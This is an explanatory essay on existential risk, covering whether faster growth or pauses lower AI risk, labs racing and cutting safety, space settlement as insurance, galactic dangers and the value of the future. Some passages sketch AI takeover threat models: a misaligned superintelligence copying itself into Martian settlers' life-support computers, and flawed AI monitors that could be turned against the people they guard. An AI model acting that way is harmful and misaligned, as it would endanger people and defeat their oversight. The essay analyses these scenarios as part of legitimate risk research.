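Stopping at level 1 would be safer at first. After a century the total would be only 0.2, giving humanity an 82 percent chance of surviving that long. But after a thousand years the total would be 2 and the chance 14 percent. In this example, someone who cares only about the next century should want to stop, while someone who cares about the next thousand years should want to hurry. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people who care most about the distant future ask for the most caution.

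The conclusion depends on level 3 being safe. If level 2 lasted forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain however fast progress went, and faster progress would only bring it sooner. If the yearly risk at each level stayed constant, humanity could expect to last 500 years at level 1 but only 100 at level 2.

It also depends on everything speeding up together. Suppose companies bring level 2 forward by ten years, but the defences that make level 3 safe still arrive on their original date. Humanity spends ten extra years at 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and the total rises from 0.60 to 0.68. An earlier, longer version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), includes a more extreme case, in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace and faster technology makes catastrophe certain. Something similar could happen with AI if models improved faster while lawmakers and safety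 researchers worked at their usual pace.

### Richer societies can buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument is that growth makes people willing to pay for protection. As in Jones's models, people become less willing to risk their lives for extra consumption as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore think existential risk could follow what economists call a "Kuznets curve", first rising and then falling as a country gets richer, as smog has done in many cities.

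In their model, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β. A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and x is the share they actually consume. People give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky products. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it.

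Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount as before, x falls to one half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, so people can become safer without giving up any consumption.

Whether they do so depends again on γ, the speed at which extra consumption loses value. If γ is above 1, a planner who weighs consumption against safety eventually cuts the hazard fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. If γ is 1 or less, people keep wanting more goods so strongly that catastrophe is certain in the long run. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful today, because there is more to protect.

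In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2049. Humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain from something nobody could actually do. By the same figures, halving the hazard for the next twenty years would raise it slightly more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so neither the 65 percent nor the date of the peak is a forecast.

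### When the danger comes from new inventions

Speed matters less when the danger is transition risk. If humanity runs ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, it has about a 90 percent chance of surviving them whether they take ten years or five. The only way to reduce the danger is to skip some experiments or make them safer.

Running experiments at the same time could also be worse than running them one by one, for example if nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly hazard as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If progress is m times as fast, the yearly hazard is m^ζ times as high but lasts only 1/m as long, so total transition risk changes by a factor of m^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers this risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises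 it if ζ is above 1.

The table below adds transition risk to the earlier example, with ζ = 2. State risk is 0.6 at normal speed and falls as progress speeds up.

| Speed | State risk | Total if transition risk is 0.15 at normal speed | Total if transition risk is 2.4 at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.20 | 1.28 | 2.40 |
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Double | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5.10 |
| Four times | 0.15 | 0.75 | 9.75 |

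Doubling the speed is safest when transition risk is small, but halving it is safest when that risk is large. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that with any state risk at all, the safest growth rate "remains positive". The article concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". That conclusion does not follow, because the safest speed can be above zero and still well below today's speed.

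If a planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety, acceleration can lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This depends partly on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as testing sewage for new viruses does. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model gives too much weight to shared protection and that other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

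For AI, it matters a great deal whether transition risk or state risk is larger. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, where their argument for speed is weakest. A model that hackers can misuse for as long as it stays online poses something closer to state risk. But ending that danger requires a safer successor, and a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

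The blog Faster, please!, in *AI acceleration*, used the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But they write that their paper is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow technology as a whole. That standard is easy to apply to experiments on dangerous viruses, which few other industries need, but harder to apply to AI, because if AI speeds up all of science, slowing it would slow everything else too.

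### Whether the danger ever falls

These arguments all depend on there being a safer future to reach. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have described the present as a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to prevent that. If the danger never falls, faster progress cannot save us, and Bostrom's case for very long delays fails too.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it. He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it, according to a summary of his paper "High risk, low reward". But he was responding to an early draft in which consumption drove the risk, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology, since a society could learn to make a deadlier virus even if its consumption stopped growing.

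One possible answer, given in *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, is that ideas do no damage until somebody builds something with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that they have since changed the model so that technology itself raises the hazard, and that the revised model withstands the criticism.

The new model answers Thorstad's objection as he stated it, but it simply assumes that restraint is strong enough, meaning that β is greater than α. If α were 2 and β were 1, doubling technology while holding consumption steady would double the hazard (2² × 1/2), even though people gave up half of what they could consume. The paper acknowledges that in such a world catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, and no historical data show which world we live in.

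The evidence on whether rich societies put enough effort into safety is mixed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that data are consistent with the idea that societies come to put safety ahead of growth. But rich countries cleaned up their city air, which their own voters breathe, much faster than they cut carbon dioxide, which harms people everywhere and for centuries. As with carbon dioxide, most of the benefit of reducing extinction risk goes to foreigners and future generations. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulation and spending that also prevents smaller disasters.

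Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) describes a world in which the danger would not fall by itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. If anyone could make them from common materials, and only one person in a million wanted to use them, about 8,000 people today would have both the means and the desire.

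Bostrom does not claim to know that a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If one does, faster progress would not make it less dangerous, and we could not uninvent it. People could protect themselves only by avoiding it or preparing for it, and he thinks preparation might require very effective policing and much stronger global government. Wealth could help pay for these, but such powers could also lead to a lock-in.

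The same worry applies when the present is fairly safe and the danger ahead is large. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* compares growth to climbing a "risk mountain" and suggests that staying put might be better if we are still near the bottom and the peak is very high. In the three-level example, if the hazard at level 1 were 0.01 percent a year, humanity could wait there about 5,000 years before taking on as much risk as the climb involves. But waiting that long would be better than climbing only if people used the time to find a safer route.

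### Rivals who cut safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner who chooses for the whole world, but in reality many companies and governments choose separately. Suppose two equally capable laboratories are racing to build a superintelligence. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if the winner was careful and 20 percent if it was hasty. A hasty laboratory beats a careful one nine times out of ten. Each laboratory values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 20, and disaster at 0.

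| One laboratory's expected value | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 57 | 24 |
| It is hasty | 74 | 48 |

Each laboratory does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry, which raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 20 percent and leaves each with 48 when both could have had 57. Both are acting sensibly by their own standards. If each valued a safe victory by its rival at 90 instead of 20, a laboratory that trusted its rival to be careful would do better to be careful too (90 compared with 81).

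Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general version in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks affects who wins more than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that giving up a little safety would put it ahead, and the leader has to worry about this.

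This finding is a problem for Musk's proposal that laboratories inspect each other's new models, because the inspections would show each laboratory how close the race was. Inspections would be safer if the laboratories had already agreed on how to respond to an alarming discovery.

A comment in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of being conquered can keep countries racing to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could reduce the total risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough. The races between AI companies and between the United States and China look like plausible examples of such a failure, because nobody in them has both the authority and the incentive to choose safety for everyone.

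### Slowing down to learn

In the three-level example, waiting ten years at level 1 adds 0.02 to the total. The wait is worthwhile if researchers use it to cut the danger of level 2 by more than 4 percent, since 4 percent of 0.5 is 0.02. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much a month of research improves safety.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzes a hypothetical laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI models and researching safety. Its AI models can already write software without human help, and at full speed the laboratory needs 18 months to build one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Running a model creates state risk and moving to a stronger one creates transition risk, but safety knowledge lowers both.

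At full speed, the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI, is 75 percent. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable and improving fastest.

Under the policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay", the laboratory first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of that year it has four times as much. It can then develop stronger models at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Every new model arrives a year late, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent.

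Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the service's value over five years, because much more computing power is available later, but they lose all of it over two years. A company that needs revenue to pay for its data centres might not survive the delay. In another version, the laboratory learns for only seven and a half months and then serves customers while it develops stronger models. This version loses 4.1 percent of the five-year value and also leaves an 8 percent risk, but it requires safety research to be more productive.

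These numbers come from the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters supplied the 75 percent and the 18 months, and guessed that a system of outside risk assessments would reduce the danger to 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a year's pause and calculates that, to produce the same improvement, each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After twelve months, about 36 percent of the hazard would remain, which together with a little risk from the pause itself gives the 40 percent.

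Nobody has measured the 8.3 percent. We therefore can't use the model to test whether a pause would work, because it is built on the forecasters' belief that delay and oversight would help. We can use it to work out what follows if they are right, and how wrong they can be before the conclusion changes. For example, the 8 percent risk for the year-long policy already assumes that research is only 69 percent as productive as their judgments imply. If research were as productive as they imply, the risk would be 2 percent.

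Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. To keep both promises, the regulator would need enough safety knowledge to halve the last model's hazard almost six times. Even if all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were only half as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

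If safety research produced nothing, slowing development could raise the risk. Capping the share of computing power used for research on stronger models would then add about 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because the laboratory would spend longer running dangerous models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this argument for speed, and it applies to AI if researchers learn nothing from the extra time.

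The best time to pause depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If they do, and research is equally productive throughout, the laboratory should pause at the start. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless and stronger models make research three times as productive, it should wait about nine months. That fits Bostrom's advice to slow down near the end, but waiting lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

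Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that the danger ends once the last model is finished. He also represents the rival only by the one-year limit on delay. A real rival might speed up if it saw the leader pause, or slow down too if it trusted the leader.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should choose rules before anyone knows how dangerous AI is, when the company developing it often knows more than the regulator. People can learn about a technology by using more of it, which is risky if they can't undo that step, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company is also more willing to take risks than the public is, because it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success.

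The economists, both at MIT, prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. It caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator changes the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and the company may go slower. A company that likes risk will usually go up to the cap. If it stops short, it has probably learned something worrying, and the public benefits from its restraint.

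A regulator might also announce a strict rule and later be tempted to abandon it. For example, if researchers proved three years into a fixed ten-year ban that the technology was safe, the regulator might want to lift the ban early. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, of the rules that give the best worst-case protection, only the adaptive limit avoids this problem. At every stage, the regulator would still choose that limit if it were deciding afresh, so it has no reason to abandon it.

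The theorem does not specify how high the cap should be, which depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how quickly people can learn to make it safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the result holds when waiting gives researchers time to reduce the harm, as in Gan's model. But they consider one company under one regulator, whereas a cap in the United States would not stop a laboratory in China. Their model also treats a world without the new technology as free of danger. If AI would help to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, the regulator should allow it to advance somewhat faster than the model implies.

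## Whether spreading into space makes civilisation safer

Slowing AI would not remove the other dangers on Earth, and economic growth may never remove them either. Some people hope that settling other planets would end the time of perils, because a disaster that killed everyone on one planet might spare the rest. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the danger will probably not fall for good. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) replies with the insurance argument that independent settlements are unlikely to all die out at once.

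### The insurance argument

Suppose each settled planet has a 10 percent chance per century of losing its whole population to causes that affect that planet alone. The chance that two such planets both lose their populations in the same century is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and the chance for three is 0.1 percent. If survivors always resettle an empty planet before the next century begins, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years on one planet, 10,000 years on two and 100,000 years on three.

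A single danger could also kill every settlement at once. If the chance of this is c per century, and each of n settlements also has an independent chance q of dying from other causes, the chance of extinction per century is c + (1 − c) × q^n. The last column of the table uses a value of 5 percent for c.

| Settlements | Extinction risk per century, separate disasters only | With a shared danger of 5% |
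|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | One in 10 billion | 5.0% |

The risk never falls below 5 percent, however many settlements people build. Expansion could even increase the risk. If founding the second settlement raised the shared danger from 5 to 15 percent, the total would be about 16 percent, higher than if everyone had stayed on one planet.

Each settlement must also be able to survive without supplies from the others. A Martian town that imported its medicines and computer chips from Earth would fail soon after civilisation on Earth collapsed.

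### What a second planet would protect against

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone of Imperial College London argues against hurrying to other stars. But he accepts that self-sufficient colonies could survive an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war on Earth. Nuclear weapons work in space, but it would be very hard to hit every inhabited moon, planet and space station.

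Asteroid and comet impacts are the clearest reason to settle a second planet, but also among the least urgent. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million per year for an impact that would wipe us out. He concludes that without space technology we could survive for only a "minuscule fraction" of Earth's remaining habitable time. At the rate he cites, however, the average wait for such an impact is 100 million years, about a tenth of the billion habitable years Earth has left.

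Stone adds that almost none of these disasters would make Earth less habitable than Mars. People in a well-stocked shelter on Earth would still have air to breathe and soil to farm once the disaster had passed, and the shelter would cost far less than a colony. Ćirković agrees that refuges, food stores and DNA banks could help humanity last longer, but thinks many of them would work better in space. One advantage of a colony over a shelter is that its people would already be raising children and training engineers when the disaster came.

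Settling a second planet would give partial protection against pandemics. The trip to Mars takes several months, so passengers with a fast-acting disease would fall ill before they landed. A virus that caused no symptoms for a year could still reach Mars undetected, and somebody could deliberately release a virus on both planets.

A second planet would offer little protection against a misaligned superintelligence. Radio signals reach Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, so the system could copy itself into the computers that ran the settlers' air supply. It would also have a reason to go there if it needed energy and materials. Mars might help with lesser AI disasters, such as a plague designed with AI and released only on Earth. But the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10 percent, which is 100,000 times the chance of a lethal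 impact in the next century. If these figures are right, a Martian colony would protect mainly against the smaller risks.

### Weapons and distrust

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would increase the shared danger by multiplying weapons and conflicts. Any fast spacecraft is a potential weapon. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at 100 kilometres a second carries as much energy as 1.2 million tonnes of TNT, the yield of a large hydrogen bomb. People who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The natural risk from asteroids is about one in a million per century, so the ability to deflect them would add more danger than it removed if the chance of catastrophic misuse were any higher.

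Deudney also warns, in a passage that Rendall quotes, that giant energy beams could attack targets across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. He thinks the distances beyond that are too great for such rapid attacks. Rendall answers that a slower attack might be just as bad if the energy eventually arrived, though he wonders whether interstellar beams are feasible. He also suggests that distant settlements, like Bolivia and Bhutan, might have little to fight about. Deudney's argument is therefore most worrying for the first stage of expansion, when Earth and Mars would be within easy range of each other.

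According to Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, the philosopher Émile Torres made a similar argument about settling the stars in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, drawing on Deudney's then unpublished book. Torres expects settlers to evolve into many species with different minds, religions and politics. Following the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Torres holds that people without a common government to protect them live in constant fear of each other. No government could police a galaxy, because a report of a crime would take thousands of years to arrive.

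Distance also makes trust difficult. If two civilisations are 1,000 light years apart, each sees the other as it was 1,000 years ago. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take 2,000 years to arrive. The defenders would see it launch after 1,000 years, leaving them another 1,000 to prepare. If the fleet travelled at 99 percent of the speed of light, they would have about 10 years. Each side might therefore feel safer attacking first.

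### Ćirković's reply to Torres

Ćirković answers that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who copy and redesign themselves would leave it behind. This is the weakest part of his reply, because even peaceful civilisations could strike first out of fear. It also conflicts with his later argument that a civilisation devoted to making spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. Such competition is natural selection among civilisations, and it would favour those that expand aggressively.

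He is more convincing when he argues that plunder is a poor reason to invade another civilisation. An invasion fleet would be far from its supplies, desperate defenders could destroy whatever it had come to take, and billions of other stars would be undefended. Fanatics might still want to spread their beliefs, but he expects them to send messages instead of armies, because broadcasting takes far fewer resources.

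Torres also imagines weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least 6 × 10^50 joules, which is what converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. This makes a galaxy-destroying bomb look absurd, but an attacker could kill everyone in a galaxy without moving its stars, for example with self-replicating weapons that gathered energy and materials as they spread.

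His best point is that Torres treats all settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system and years or decades between neighbouring stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Governments would face the problems Torres describes only across much larger distances, so Torres's argument is a poor reason to oppose a town on Mars.

Ćirković adds that people on Earth will probably diverge too as they alter their bodies and minds, and that they could attack each other more easily than people spread across space could. He argues that if diversity leads to war, governments would have to suppress it everywhere. He finds this conclusion repugnant because many of history's worst atrocities were attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that different peoples on one planet can at least share a police force. Ćirković also argues that staying on Earth would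 leave the galaxy to any aliens who wanted it, and that if Torres is right about war, humanity would then be an easy target for them.

### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

Stone accepts that spreading out protects against dangers with a limited range, such as an exploding star, but argues that others could spread across the galaxy. His argument does not require civilisations to hate each other. Self-replicating probes could find and attack every inhabited planet. Strange matter, which is hypothetical, might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. A hostile superintelligence could use either.

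Vacuum decay would be worse because nobody could stop it. Empty space may be stable only until a large enough bubble of a lower-energy state appears somewhere, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a crystal forms and spreads. The bubble would then grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Stone gives his best guesses for ten such dangers, including these five:

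| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

He considers it extremely likely that at least one of the ten dangers on his full list is real and could end a galactic civilisation. If the dangers were independent, his figures would put that chance at 99.6 percent. They are not, because his high figures for machines, superintelligence and aliens all depend on attackers having an advantage over defenders. If defenders have the advantage, all three figures should be lower.

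The next step in his argument is that many independent civilisations would each have a chance to start such a disaster. If there are N of them and each has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 100,000 civilisations has a one in 100,000 chance of doing this, the probability that at least one does is about 63 percent. With a million civilisations, it exceeds 99.99 percent. If the 100,000 civilisations run the same risk every century, the probability reaches 86 percent after two centuries and 99 percent after five. These figures are the same whether civilisations act from malice, by accident or, as Stone thinks most likely, to end suffering on a vast scale.

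### The government it would take

Stone thinks that only an extraordinary government could prevent such a disaster. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every way to start a galactic catastrophe, watch for anyone attempting one and have the power to stop them. It would also have to bring any alien civilisations into the system. Stone says that some of these requirements "basically describe God", and suggests that people may need to build a superintelligence before they leave for the stars. He would ban interstellar travel until they have solved the problem.

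He admits that his proposal has "very authoritarian vibes". It would also be a deliberate lock-in, and a government with the wrong values would itself be an existential catastrophe. The proposal would be worth that risk only if the galactic dangers were both real and likely.

### Whether physics allows such disasters

The case for vacuum decay is weaker than Stone's table suggests. His 50 percent is close to physicists' average estimate that decay is possible, but somebody would also have to be able to trigger it. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 researchers about both questions for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum could decay and, if it could, an 18.8 percent chance that some technology, however advanced, could reliably set it off. Multiplying the two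 gives about a 9 percent chance that decay could be reliably triggered.

The second average does not match the individual answers. Five respondents gave 90 percent or more, so the average of the 20 replies must be at least 22.5 percent, even if everyone else said zero. The split among respondents is more informative. Eleven put the chance at zero, and several of them argued that if anything could trigger decay, the hot early universe would already have done so. The five who gave high figures argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything physically possible. That seems too strong. The laws of physics permit a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

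*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay at about 25 percent. One possible route would take less than a kilojoule of energy, about enough to lift a suitcase onto a roof. But it may be impossible to engineer, because a huge number of Higgs particles would have to converge on a tiny point in one exact pattern, and no known interaction of matter could arrange them that way.

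Stone has also changed his mind about war. In 2025 he expected attackers to win in the end, but in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026) he thinks physics probably favours defenders. For example, an attacker firing a laser from ten light years away sees the target as it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. A space station that changed course at random could easily avoid it, though a planet could not. Stone now gives a 20 to 70 percent chance, "depending on the day", that galactic dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation.

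### Whether anyone could outrun a disaster

Flying apart at high speed would not by itself put space probes out of each other's reach. A reader suggested that it would in a reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, reasoning that the probes would separate at nearly twice the speed of light, so no single disaster could catch them all. But speeds this high do not simply add. If two probes leave in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light, each moves away from the other at (0.7 + 0.7)/(1 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 94 percent of the speed of light, so a signal from one can still catch the other.

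The expansion of space eventually puts some places out of reach. Two galaxies each 10 billion light years from us, in opposite directions, are already safe from each other because they are 20 billion light years apart, beyond Ord's limit of 16.5 billion. But probes would take more than ten billion years to settle them.

Until then, safety depends on speed and a head start. If a bubble of vacuum decay began at home a million years after a probe had left, it would catch a probe travelling at half the speed of light after another million years. Catching one travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would take 99 million years. In the simple model in *Destroying the universe*, settlements at the frontier can survive, but most of the value in the region humanity could reach is lost. Fast probes are a partial answer to Stone because something would remain, but they would not protect the people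 left behind.

### Monitors that travel with the settlers

Settlers could take AI monitors with them to stop anyone from starting a disaster. In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader argued that superintelligence would almost certainly come before an interstellar civilisation and would already control everything people built in space. Stone replied that the first ships might leave earlier, and that their passengers might refuse to submit to an AI when it caught up with them.

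His later post quotes a milder version by Jacob Watts, in which the monitors have little power themselves, delete everything they see that is unrelated to a catastrophe, and alert others if they find a threat. This would be much less oppressive than an all-powerful ruler, and it may be enough if starting a disaster takes equipment that is hard to hide, such as an accelerator the size of a solar system. It would be less likely to work against a danger that fits inside a laboratory.

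Monitors would need to be trustworthy for billions of years. Machines can check copies of their software against each other, so they might keep their purpose longer than human institutions do. But if every settlement used copies of the same flawed system, the flaw could disable all the monitors at once or turn them against the people they were meant to protect. The plan therefore requires people to solve misalignment first.

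### Similar or independent

The formula that gave 63 percent assumes that each civilisation's chance of triggering a disaster is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 99 percent chance that triggering a disaster is physically impossible, and a 1 percent chance that it is possible and each civilisation has a one in 1,000 chance of doing it. The average chance per civilisation is still one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one of the 100,000 triggers a disaster is only about 1 percent, because there is a 99 percent chance that no number of attempts would work.

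Similar values would have much the same effect. Stone says in a 2026 post that galactic disasters become inevitable only if civilisations are powerful, numerous and free to diverge, so removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or all run similar AI systems, perhaps none of them would risk destroying the galaxy, even if they disagreed about everything else. He considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed.

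But the insurance argument holds only if settlements fail independently, and similar settlements can fail together. If they all share one AI system, a single fault can bring them all down. Making them different protects against such faults but gives more people the chance to do something reckless. This suggests there is a best number of independent settlements, as Stone concludes from Ord's remark that settling space both lowers and raises existential risk.

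The earlier example shows how small that number might be. Each settlement still has a 10 percent chance per century of dying out on its own, but now also a one in 1,000 chance of destroying all the others.

| Settlements | Extinction risk per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Three settlements are safest. If each had a one in a million chance of destroying the rest, the safest number would still be only six, because a few settlements already provide almost all the protection. To use more stars, a civilisation could send machines to gather energy without founding independent societies there, an option Stone considers.

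His other options include limiting the resources any civilisation may own, with a stronger enforcer or an alliance of neighbours to uphold the limit. An enforcer could become corrupt, and an alliance would have to hold together among billions of civilisations. Stone does not choose between these plans. He thinks AI alignment and helping the world reflect carefully on its future are the most useful things to work on now, since an aligned superintelligence would probably replace any plan people made today.

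Waiting to solve these problems would put few galaxies out of reach, as Ord's figures showed. Aliens would be a reason to go sooner, because a civilisation that stayed small might have no say in how others handled these dangers. An early launch would not necessarily be irreversible, because a faster ship could overtake it. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 years to reach a star ten light years away. A ship that left 50 years later at half the speed of light would arrive 30 years earlier. Its passengers would then have to persuade those on the slower ship to accept rules that the earlier group had never agreed to.

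## Whether a civilisation that survives would use its future well

A civilisation could avoid extinction, cure ageing and settle thousands of planets, and still do terrible things. Ancient Athens was one of the most inventive cities of its time, and it relied on slaves. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that our descendants could make equally serious mistakes without noticing. He thinks preventing such mistakes may matter about as much as preventing extinction. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

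### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) splits the value of the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by AI that creates nothing of value. "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if we survive, as a share of the best future we could realistically reach. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best realistic future a value of 1, so the expected value of the future is

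surviving × flourishing.

MacAskill thinks we have a better than 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve less than 10 percent of the value we could. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10, the expected value is 8 percent of the best future (0.8 × 0.1). Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10 percent (1 × 0.1). Raising the share we achieve from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good, even if the risk stayed the same (0.8 × 0.125).

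On this scale, a future worth 10 percent is as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Most people would surely refuse to trade a peaceful, happy world for that gamble, so they must value such a world at more than 10 percent. MacAskill therefore needs a strong argument that even a world like this would waste most of its potential, or that we are unlikely to get one.

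### Moral catastrophes, past and future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) begin by pointing out that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today, tens of billions of farm animals a year lead miserable lives, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

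Not everyone gives animals that much weight, but people with very different values also think the world is going badly wrong. Opponents of abortion object to the more than 70 million abortions each year, and environmentalists object to people destroying whole ecosystems. If even one of these critics is right, we are living through a disaster that most people do not recognise.

Abundance might solve some of these problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace, on an Earth where animals barely suffer. They argue that even this world could have a serious flaw.

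A surviving civilisation might mistreat digital minds, which are computer programs that have experiences and could greatly outnumber people. If people owned these minds like other software, the minds might be much worse off than they needed to be, even if none of them suffered. Giving them full rights could also go wrong, because they might multiply until they outvoted humans and human values disappeared. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

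People could also be wrong about what makes a life good. Today it makes little practical difference whether only pleasure counts or whether knowledge and friendship count too, because health and money help with all of them. But a civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between these views. It might fill planets with machines that felt constant bliss but had no knowledge or friends. This would be a triumph if only pleasure counts, but could be an almost total waste if knowledge and friendship matter too.

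### How one failure could spoil the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that doing badly on one could greatly reduce the total. Similarly, someone with good friends, plenty of money and severe depression may have a much worse life than someone who does fairly well at everything.

In their simplest example, each future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five factors, and its value is the product of the five scores. The average value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03, while one in a thousand futures has a value of about 0.48 or higher. The average is about 6.5 percent of that 0.48, and only about 1.5 percent of futures reach even half of it.

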